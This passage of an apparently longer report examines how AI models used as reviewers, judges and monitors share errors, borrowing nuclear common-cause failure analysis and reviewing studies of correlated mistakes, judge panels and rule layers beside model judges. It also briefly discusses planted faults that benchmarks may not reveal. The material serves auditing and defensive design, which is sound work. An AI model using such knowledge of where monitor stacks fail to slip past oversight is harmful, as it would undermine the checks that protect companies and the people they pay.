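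3. Assume that all identical blocks fail at once, in every division, and that their outputs take the most harmful credible values. The failure stays hidden until an accident requires the equipment to act.
4. Follow the wrong signals through the rest of the system. The other blocks work correctly, but they respond to whatever they receive.
5. Take each event in the plant's safety analysis in turn, such as a loss of outside power or a large leak of coolant, and check whether the remaining equipment would cope. In an accident, the radiation dose must stay within the legal limit, and the coolant system and containment must stay intact. For events that operators expect during the life of the plant, the dose limit is ten times stricter.
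6. Repeat this for every other set of identical blocks, and either correct each weakness or justify leaving it.

The third step means the analyst doesn't have to guess the bug. The NRC's staff concluded in the 1970s that analysing individual common-mode failures one by one would take an impossible amount of work. Preckshot also avoids that work, by grouping all the software errors that could produce the same bad output and treating them as one failure.

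Preckshot also asks whether one failure could both cause an emergency and disable the protection against it. If a reactor's ordinary control system and emergency shutdown system share a sensor, a false reading could lead the control system to push the reactor towards danger and keep the shutdown system from detecting it. The payment assistant is closer to this case than to an ordinary backup failure, because the same base model drafts the wrong payment and reviews it.

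A human operator can count as the backup only if the assumed failure does not affect the displays or controls the operator needs. The operator must also have enough information and time to decide and act, and to notice and correct a likely mistake of their own.

### Six kinds of diversity

To decide whether two blocks are really different, Preckshot distinguishes six kinds of diversity and ranks the differences within each by their effect.

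| Kind | What differs | Strongest difference | Weakest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The technical approach | Analog versus digital technology | Another arrangement of components |
| Equipment | The hardware | Other manufacturer, fundamentally different design | Another version of the same design |
| Functional | The physical action | Another mechanism, such as boron instead of control rods | Another response time |
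| Human | The people involved | Another company | Other testers or installers |
| Signal | The quantity measured | Another quantity, sensed by another physical effect | The same quantity, from a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | The program | Other algorithms, logic and structure | Another programming language |

The ranking for equipment, which is useful to anyone who buys a second vendor's model as a check, puts two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above the same design from two manufacturers. Preckshot warns that two suppliers may even sell the same circuit board under different labels.

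No single kind of diversity is always sufficient. A non-digital system easily counts as diverse from a digital one. Two digital systems with different hardware from different manufacturers also need different software, or else different functions and signals. If one developer builds both on similar equipment, Preckshot would probably require different software plus a difference in function or signal. These differences don't help if the two systems depend on each other, because the analyst then assumes they fail together.

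These rankings are engineering judgement. Preckshot cites Knight and Leveson to warn that programmers too often make similar mistakes, but calls the data "very sparse". The NRC later published a method for scoring diversity numerically, but its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) tells reviewers not to accept a score as the only proof, because nobody has benchmarked the method.

### Current policy in the United States

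*Branch Technical Position 7-19* is the guide for NRC staff who review digital control systems. It implements a policy that the Commission approved in 2023, which has four points:

- The applicant must assess the plant's defences against common-cause failure, in as much depth as the system's importance to risk requires.
- The applicant must analyse each assumed failure with realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach, or both.
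- The assessment must show that the failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it contributes little to risk. Otherwise the plant needs a diverse means of doing the same job or a different one that copes with the event.
- The control room must have displays and manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to affect, unless the applicant shows that another approach is as safe.

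The third point relaxes the 1993 policy, which required a diverse means whenever a common-mode failure could disable a safety function. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reports that regulators everywhere see a need for diversity but accept different ways of demonstrating it.

An applicant can also remove a failure from consideration by testing every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every logic path the software can execute, but only simple devices can be tested this thoroughly. For systems less important to safety, reviewers may instead accept a qualitative argument based on design, development quality and operating experience.

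The NRC also considers false actions, which can be worse than no action. If part of an emergency cooling system starts and the display wrongly shows success, the operator may need longer to understand the problem than if nothing had started.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

An auditor of AI controls can reason in the same order, first assuming that the base model has failed, then marking every control that depends on it as failed, and then looking at what remains. They don't need to know whether the cause is a bias, a knowledge gap or a planted fault. They can also treat two controls as the same until someone shows that they differ, which is close to Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule that "unknown is not independent". The most harmful credible output of a failed reviewer is a confident approval, since an error message would alert someone.

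The conditions for human operators also apply. The member of staff in control (e) does not meet the first, because the assumed failure affects the summary they rely on. A model that reads free text can't be tested exhaustively, so an auditor can't rule out a shared fault that way.

The method is harder to apply in other respects. A nuclear analyst starts with a list of accidents that the plant's safety analysis has already worked through, and physical limits define an acceptable result. A company has no such list of what its assistant might do wrong, and it must decide how large a loss it can accept. If the auditor leaves a type of wrong payment off the list, the analysis won't show whether any control would catch it.

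Protection logic is also fixed. It compares measurements with set values, and the plant runs the same software until someone changes it under a controlled procedure. If a company rents a model, the provider may have updated it since the last audit. Even without an update, step 4 is difficult to apply to AI controls because, unlike a relay receiving a given voltage, a working reviewer given a misleading summary has no fixed correct response.

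Finally, a failed protection block has a limited set of output signals, so an analyst can work out which values would do the most harm. A language model can fail in an open-ended number of ways, and the worst failure depends on what its tools let it do. An auditor has far fewer harmful outputs to consider if an assistant can only draft payments than if it can also edit the list of approved payees.

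## How often different models make the same mistake

An auditor who treats two models as the same until shown otherwise needs a way to compare them. Language models are fairly easy to compare, because public leaderboards record every answer that hundreds of them give to the same exam questions. Several groups have used these records to count how often models from different companies get the same questions wrong.

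### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It covered more than 350 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, using data from two leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options each. The other, Stanford's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each.

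When both models in a pair answered a HELM question incorrectly, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, against 12.7% for random picks. Every pair on that leaderboard matched more often than random picks would, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

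More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies made them. According to the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the HELM data, when two models are both wrong, they pick the same wrong option about 13.5 percentage points more often if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both are average. Comparing the answers of two more accurate models is therefore less likely to reveal a mistake when both fail on the same question. This doesn't mean that they fail together more often, because they also make fewer mistakes.

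Smaller studies have found similar results. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, with all 37 models choosing the same wrong answer on some questions.

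*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors, but weaker models may have outvoted the best one. Chen found that a vote among three models of unequal quality usually did worse than the best of the three.

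How much this matters for the payment controls depends on how the reviewer works. If it calculates the payment itself and compares the result with the draft, it will pass a wrong draft only if both models make the same mistake. If they make different mistakes, the amounts won't match and the payment will be held.

### What this does to judging and hiring

Kim and colleagues tested this kind of reviewer by using the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes they shared. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Some judges' scores were especially inflated for models from their own company. A company that checks a cheap assistant with a stronger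 model in this way will therefore tend to overestimate the assistant.

In the hiring test, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its list. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. That share rose only slightly when employers were restricted to one company's models or to the latest model from each company, but it rose much more when they all used the same model.

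Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so rejecting them wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, an applicant whom every model rejects is much like a bad payment that every model passes. Adding more models helped far less than it would have if the models had decided independently.

In a further simulation, employers hired the best-fitting applicants when each used a recent model. The recent models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A company could likewise do worse by replacing a good reviewer with a poor one just for variety.

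### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. To correct for this, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

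An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong, while CAPA counts them as agreeing only when they give the same answer. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near tie between two options doesn't count as a firm choice.

The first step is to find the observed agreement. For each question *x*, let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the two models give to option *o*. If each model drew its answer at random using these probabilities, the chance of a match would be the sum of their products. The average over all the questions *D* is

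$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Next comes the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and let $|O(x)|$ be the number of options. Then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

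The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option, assuming that all wrong options are equally attractive. CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The agreement score is 0 if the models agree as often as unrelated models would, 1 if they always agree, and negative if they agree less often than chance.

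Take two models that each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answer. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.653. Suppose they miss ten questions in common and pick the same wrong option on six of them. Both are right on 70 questions, so they agree on 76 in all, and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31.

CAPA also counts shared correct answers, so it would still be 0.13 if these two models never picked the same wrong option. Tieman and Markou object to this because an auditor who relies on a backup needs to know what happens when the first model fails.

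CAPA also doesn't correct for difficulty. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets 60% of the remaining 50 right. Both models still score 80% and share no cause of error, but their CAPA is about 0.15. The formula uses each model's average accuracy, so any variation in difficulty shows up as agreement, as in Eckhardt and Lee's variance term.

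### Similar judges and more capable models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. They chose 8,707 difficult exam questions from the MMLU-Pro set, all of which make sense without their answer options. Each model answered every question twice, once with the options and once in its own words. The researchers calculated CAPA scores and true accuracy from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the answers in the models' own words right or wrong, without an answer key.

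All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this is deserved, because a model that resembles a capable judge is likely to be capable too. After Goel and colleagues removed the effect of accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, generally lower for the larger judges but still statistically significant for all nine. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet when both models were given multiple-choice options, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

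This is a correlation. To show that similarity causes the favouritism, someone would have to make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's abilities, which Goel and colleagues consider an open problem. They also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers tended to improve more if the two made different mistakes, even after allowing for the gap in their accuracy.

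Their most worrying result is that more accurate models had higher average CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained further to follow instructions, and Mamba models, which have a different internal design from most language models, largely followed it too. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found using another measure, but both groups used the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so the results are not fully independent.

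### Questions that every model gets wrong

You can't tell from figures for pairs how often all the models in a group fail together, so Chen measured this directly. The largest tests used all 67 models in the study, including leading models from 2026. The table shows how often all the models were wrong on each type of question.

| Type of question | Models | Questions every model missed | All-wrong rate (95% interval) |
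|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (up to about 3%) |
| Science, own words | up to 52 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

For the first row, Chen also used the pairwise correlations to predict how often all 67 models would fail the same question. The prediction was 2.1% using the average correlation and 2.3% using a separate correlation for each pair. Both amount to about seven questions, but all 67 models failed 17. The predictions were accurate for pairs but fell further below the actual rate as Chen added models, which is what a shared cause would produce.

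The gap between 5.2% and 2.3% rests on 17 questions. If five of them had a faulty answer key, the rate would be 3.6%. Some of the marking may be wrong. Chen describes MATH-500 as part of a "saturated" set of benchmarks, meaning that leading models have nearly mastered it, yet the best of the 67 models got only 83.6% of these questions right. A program marked the answers, and Chen warns that the results are sensitive to how it picks the final answer out of a longer response. An earlier version had underrated one model by 26 percentage points, and Chen re-marked everything. If the program didn't recognise the form of a correct answer, it would mark every model that used that form wrong. Reading the 17 questions and their answers could settle this.

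The size of the gap also depends on the statistical method. An earlier analysis of the same data used the wrong type of correlation, predicted 0.16%, and suggested that the true rate was 32 times as high. Chen corrected this in the paper, and the estimated ratio is now 2.5, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. The programming result is in the same direction but is based on only five problems.

In the science rows, the results depend heavily on whether the models were given answers to choose from. With four options, there was no question that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen removed the options from the same questions, there were ten out of 79 that every model got wrong. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million, so a lucky guess can easily hide a gap in knowledge that all of them share. The rates without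 options may be closer to what a company would see, because an assistant that drafts a payment has no list of four possible amounts. However, a reviewer that can only choose between pass and hold can also be right by luck.

### Hard questions or a shared cause

None of this explains why the models fail together. They may share a false belief, or the questions may be too hard for any of them.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that difficulty explains most of it. The study used past results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between pairs was 0.498, far above chance. Zinner then fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

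$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(s_i-d_j)}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's skill, $d_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Subtracting this probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) leaves the part that skill and difficulty don't explain. The median correlation between two models' remainders was −0.018, which is practically zero.

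An auditor should be cautious about relying on this study. Future Shock, a website that tracks AI developments, published it in August 2026 under the names of Nicholas Zinner and "Beacon Bot", which is apparently software. The site published only summary reports of the evidence, so outsiders can't recalculate the results from the original answers. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough shared questions to compare. The study reports these limits, but it is weaker evidence than the work of Kim and of Goel, which both appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

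The drop from 0.498 to −0.018 is also less dramatic than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. The first, CAPA, counts identical answers, whereas the second compares right and wrong results after an adjustment. More importantly, Zinner's method estimates difficulty from the same models it then compares, so it can't distinguish a hard question from a blind spot that all of them share, and either would give a result near zero.

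The method can detect a blind spot that only some models share, because the others will get those questions right. But a minority of pairs could have strongly connected mistakes even if the median is near zero, so the median is the wrong figure for a company that uses one particular pair as assistant and reviewer.

Zinner also ran a more careful test by giving ten model services the same 1,500 new questions. Even after the adjustment, a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093) remained between models from different families, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

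Goel and colleagues also considered question difficulty, and concluded that it was not a significant confounder in their finding that errors become more alike as models improve. They found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain that trend. It could still explain much of the overall level of agreement.

Difficulty in this sense also can't fully explain why models choose the same wrong option. A question can be hard because no answer looks right, in which case wrong answers should be spread across the options, or because one wrong option is tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't allow for this. A human exam candidate might also choose the tempting option, so models choosing it together doesn't prove that they have a common ancestor.

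Tieman and Markou allowed for some wrong answers being more popular than others. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. To estimate how often two models would pick the same wrong answer by chance, they measured how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided on each question. If the other models all pick the same wrong option, two models that also pick it provide little evidence of being alike. But the baseline also includes the chance that both models are wrong, which was calculated from overall error rates, so variation in question difficulty can still raise the result.

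Tieman and Markou wanted to know whether ordinary writing could reveal which models would fail together. Each model wrote 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then ran the texts through a compression program, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They also compressed copies with the characters in random order, and used these to remove the part of the similarity that came from the characters alone.

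Models whose writing differed more by this measure shared fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.216 (interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly so on only four. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The effect is modest, and even the least similar pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance.

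Patterns in the writing samples predicted which pairs of models fail together, even though the samples were unrelated to the exam questions. This is some evidence that properties of the models themselves, and not only the difficulty of the questions, contribute to shared errors. The study doesn't identify those properties, and nobody has yet tested whether a company that picks reviewers based on these patterns catches more errors.

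In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested decisions rather than exam answers. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap, then measured how closely what was left correlated between models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models.

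Those remainders aren't necessarily errors, because two good models may both react sensibly to a falling price, and that would also count as correlation. The study had only 21 pairs, all made from the same seven models. It adds a different kind of task to the evidence that capable models behave alike, but it can't show how much of that similarity comes from shared mistakes.

Different models can also make the same mistake because they receive the same false information. Ross and colleagues ran simulated markets in which every trading agent received the same false commentary about the asset's value. They tested three models from two providers, one at a time, alongside traders that bought and sold at random. With neutral commentary, all three models moved the price towards its true value. With the false commentary, a market made up entirely of these agents had pricing errors five to seven times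 as large as those in a market with only random traders. The shared commentary caused these errors, and changing the model didn't remove them. In the payment example, a reviewer from a second vendor faces the same problem if it reads the same false supplier record as the assistant.

Zinner's own experiments with shared wrong evidence were much less conclusive, and the results for the newer set of models were compatible with no effect. The difference may be because Ross and colleagues used persistent commentary that all pointed in one direction, or because the tasks differed.

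### What a provider's name tells an auditor

Two models from the same company are somewhat more likely to share errors. In the Hugging Face data of Kim and colleagues, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by another 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while having above-average accuracy in both models added 13.5. Chen compared 15 models from nine providers and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of subjects. On harder questions, the correlations were 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

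Two of the studies found no provider effect, but neither rules one out. Ross and colleagues list two models from each of four companies, so at most four of their 21 pairs could have had the same provider. Zinner grouped models by which questions they failed and compared those groups with a grouping by developer. The match was 0.012, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. Zinner warns that this doesn't make the provider irrelevant.

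Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the test, or some 3,000 questions, and their answers differed on only about four of these. For comparison, two Llama models known to be related agreed 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the Google and Writer models. If a buyer had bought both models to check one against the other, comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of the errors on these questions.

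An auditor can therefore treat a shared provider as a warning, but should give a company little credit for using different providers until it has compared the two models on its own cases. The exam results don't provide that comparison, because they show how models answer questions with a known correct answer, whereas a payment reviewer has to notice that something in an invoice is wrong.

Shared errors on exam questions also don't show whether a model has been compromised. The researchers studied ordinary mistakes, and a planted fault may stay inactive on every question in a benchmark. Two models descended from one with a planted fault could both carry it and still have an error correlation near zero on exams, and models without any planted fault could make many of the same mistakes in mathematics. If two vendors' models are unrelated, the second might therefore stop a payment that a planted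 fault in the first had let through, even if it adds little protection against mistakes on difficult invoices.

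## What happens when checks are stacked

The exam results cover models that answer questions. A few researchers have instead tested models as judges and counted how often a whole group misjudges the same item.

### Nine judges and a vote

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models, released in 2024 and 2025 by seven developers. Each model judged whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. Each model got between 28% and 36% of the pairs wrong.

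All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1% of the set. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on less than one pair. The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39. By the effective-votes formula, this makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, while a typical group of five was equivalent to 1.96.

Some of the 51 errors are arguable. Thirty-six of them come from the third of the pairs on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the human labels matched the panel's wrong answer. There is less room for opinion about whether an account number was altered. But the judges also shared errors on easy pairs. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

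Kohli measured the difficulty of each pair by how much the people who labelled it disagreed. A blind spot that all the judges share doesn't affect this measure, because it doesn't make people disagree. Kohli sorted the pairs into three bands by human disagreement and shuffled each judge's errors within each band, which keeps the effect of difficulty and breaks any other link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty of this kind accounts for little of the correlation. Three bands are coarse, and some pairs may be hard for language models but easy for people. An auditor has no reason to discount errors on those pairs, since a person would have caught them.

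The judges' majority vote was right 72% of the time, but it would have been right about 94% of the time if they had erred independently within each band. Kohli tried the usual remedies for this shortfall, with little success. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' output left the panel equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent judges, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, apart from one unstable method that improved results on some tasks and worsened them on another.

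Human labelers also make some of the same errors as each other. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the task. That is about twice the figure for the nine judges.

### Another prompt or another model

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used a larger panel for a task closer to invoice checking. They wanted to verify the labels on 12,726 artificially generated product listings. A judge read a listing and a claim about the product, such as that its colour is silver, and decided whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Seven models from seven developers each worked with three different prompts, which made 21 judges.

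The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Each family had only one model in the panel, so the 0.53 applies to judges with identical weights but different prompts, like the payment assistant and control (a). The 0.34 is closer to the case of control (c), the other vendor's reviewer.

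Three judges using different models and the same prompt were right on 91.8% of listings on average, compared with 89.9% for three judges using the same model and different prompts. The extra prompts still helped a little, since a single judge averaged 88.0%.

Kohli found a smaller gap, with correlations of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. But the same-family pairs were different models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel's worth fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

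Bhardwaj and colleagues saw a similar pattern in agents that carry out tasks instead of checking them. They ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one failed. Replacing one of them with a different model made their failures less correlated, but choosing that model from another vendor brought no further improvement. The 90% isn't a joint miss rate, and a mistake by the first agent may have carried over to the second. Still, the three studies together suggest that changing the model reduces shared errors more than changing the vendor does.

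The next table compares a majority vote with the best single judge. The first four rows come from Kohli and the last from Scarinci and colleagues.

| Task | Judges | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote right | Best single judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Likelier of two explanations | 9 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
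| Better of two chatbot answers | 9 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Product listings | 21 | 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |

On three of the first four tasks, a company would have done better using one good judge than all nine, although it would have needed the right answers to know which judge to keep. The panel was clearly ahead only on the product listings, where the method used to establish the right answers favours it. The program that generated each listing also labelled it. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without further review if the panel's majority agreed with it, which settled 89% of the cases. An expert decided the rest.

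They then had an expert audit 400 of the accepted labels. From this audit, they estimate that about 2% of all labels in the finished set are wrong, and that all of these errors are in cases the panel had approved. In those cases, the scoring treats the panel as right and any judge that gave the correct label as wrong. This could account for much or all of the panel's lead, which is only three percentage points. It could also hide the joint errors that matter most, where nearly every judge shares the generator's mistake.

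Some of the errors the expert found had an obvious common cause. If a listing mentioned a material in passing, the judges tended to accept it as the handle's material, regardless of what the text said the handle was made of. A payment reviewer with the same habit might take any account number on an invoice as confirmation of the payee's account number.

### Sending only the disagreements to a person

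A company might be tempted to save staff time by letting a payment through whenever two reviewing models agree and having a person open the invoice only when they don't.

Kohli's results allow a rough test of having people check only the cases where judges disagree. The nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, including 251 of the 280 that the majority got wrong. People who checked only those disagreements would have had to look at two thirds of the material and would have missed the other 29 errors, where all nine judges gave the same wrong label. The reliability of unanimous verdicts evidently depends on the task. On the sentence pairs, 9.1% of them were wrong. On the product listings, the expert found no errors in 100 unanimous verdicts, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

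McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, studied a system built on this principle. It rates the severity of computer network traffic so that security analysts know what to look at first. Two programs rate each record and a third combines their ratings. None of the three is a language model. One rater is a random forest, which combines the outputs of 500 decision trees, and the other looks up the five most similar past records.

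Each rater was wrong on just under 20% of 82,332 test records. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 3.8% of records, but both were wrong on 13.4%, and the correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.61. The raters used methods with little in common, but they learned from the same records and used the same 30 measurements of each record. Different methods can evidently share many errors when they have the same inputs.

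When the raters disagree, the system takes the more severe rating. It still under-rated the seriousness of 1,793 records, and the raters had agreed on 1,625 of these (90.6%). That percentage is high partly because the rule works so well on disagreements. If the system had averaged the raters' probabilities instead, it would have under-rated about 3,950 records, and the same 1,625 would have been 41% of them. The count is more useful than the percentage because a rule that applies only when the raters disagree cannot correct those 1,625 records.

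McDonnell and colleagues added a rule that can catch some of them. If both raters call a record normal but their probabilities indicate some uncertainty, an analyst has to look at it. This sends 6.8% of all records to analysts and cuts the under-rated share from 2.18% to 1.70%, assuming the analysts correct every error they are shown.

They also argue that better models make the problem worse because they disagree less often. Their evidence is thin. With a larger random forest, φ rose from 0.58 to 0.61 and disagreement between the raters fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of records, but they had also cut the number of measurements from 37 to 30. On hospital data, the changes were in the same direction but even smaller. Kim and Goel's work on exam questions supports the general claim more strongly.

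In another experiment, they replaced the look-up program with a third kind of algorithm, a support vector machine. On the network data, φ fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and the system under-rated fewer records. On the hospital data, used to predict which patients would be readmitted, the same change raised φ from 0.28 to 0.70 and made the under-rating worse. Nobody could have told from a description of the algorithm whether it would work well as a second reviewer.

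### A fixed rule beside four judges

All the systems so far learned their behaviour from data. Yang compared such checkers with written rules, using 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's live database or publishing a password. A control should block 560 of them, allow 379 and give a warning for the other 180.

Five controls gave a verdict on each proposed action. The first is a rule layer, software that searches the action for 174 text patterns. It uses no model, so it resembles control (d) in the payment example. The other four are models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The judges saw the action but not the human-written description, because the description often gave away the answer.

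Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 bad actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but they both missed 29 actions, or 5.2%. The rule layer missed more than either model, at 13.4%. Yet the rule layer and Opus both missed only seven actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

For Haiku and Opus, which have the same miss rate, Yang's count of equivalent independent layers is

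$$\frac{\ln(29/560)}{\ln(59/560)} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} \approx 1.32$$

Two judges that always missed the same actions would score 1, and two independent judges would score 2. The company would pay for two judges but get the protection of about one and a third. The rule layer and Opus score 2.06.

A control could also return "review", meaning that a person should decide. The table shows how many bad actions got past each stack, first with "review" counted as a catch and then as a miss. The layer counts in the last column treat it as a miss.

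| Stack | Missed if "review" is a catch | Missed if "review" is a miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 26 | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 5 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2 | 2.77 |

On the stricter count, four judges let through 19 bad actions, while one judge and a list of text patterns let through seven. Yang also tested what adding either the list or a fourth judge to each possible group of three judges would catch. The groups of three let through between 19 and 32 bad actions. The list caught between 17 and 28 of these, and a fourth judge caught between zero and 13.

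Yang later tested a judge from another vendor, the Chinese company DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of cases, and pairing it with the other judges worked no better. On the stricter count, those pairings scored between 1.26 and 1.34, about the same as the pairings among the three Claude models. Yang's judges are newer models than Kohli's, and the median φ between pairs of the original four judges was 0.43, so these results show no sign that the overlap is going away.

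A control's miss rate by itself was a poor guide to what it added to a stack. Yang extended the rule layer with patterns for cloud services, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. The stacks with three judges gained nothing from this, because the judges already caught what the new patterns caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of bad actions by itself, but it caught two or three bad actions that each group of three judges had let through.

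### How far the result reaches

Yang has a stake in the rule layer, which is the default set of rules in AgentTrust, a project Yang developed. All three sets of test cases also come from AgentTrust. Yang tuned the rules on the first set, which has 300 cases. The project team wrote the second set, which has 630, and added a rule whenever a case exposed a missing one. The rules therefore had an advantage on these two sets, which make up most of the test, and their miss rate of about 6% on them shouldn't be taken as typical.

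Yang discloses all this and has published every verdict. On the second set, removing the additions to the rules changed the verdict on only one bad action that mattered to the layer counts. So the additions probably don't explain why the rules and the judges missed different things, although the original tuning could still have contributed to the difference.

The third set contains 189 cases involving cloud accounts, databases and software build systems, which the default rules don't target. The rules missed 46 of the 87 bad actions, or 52.9%. Even if the rules err independently of another control, they let through about half of the bad actions that control misses in cases like these. Control (d) has the same limitation when a wrong payment goes to an approved supplier.

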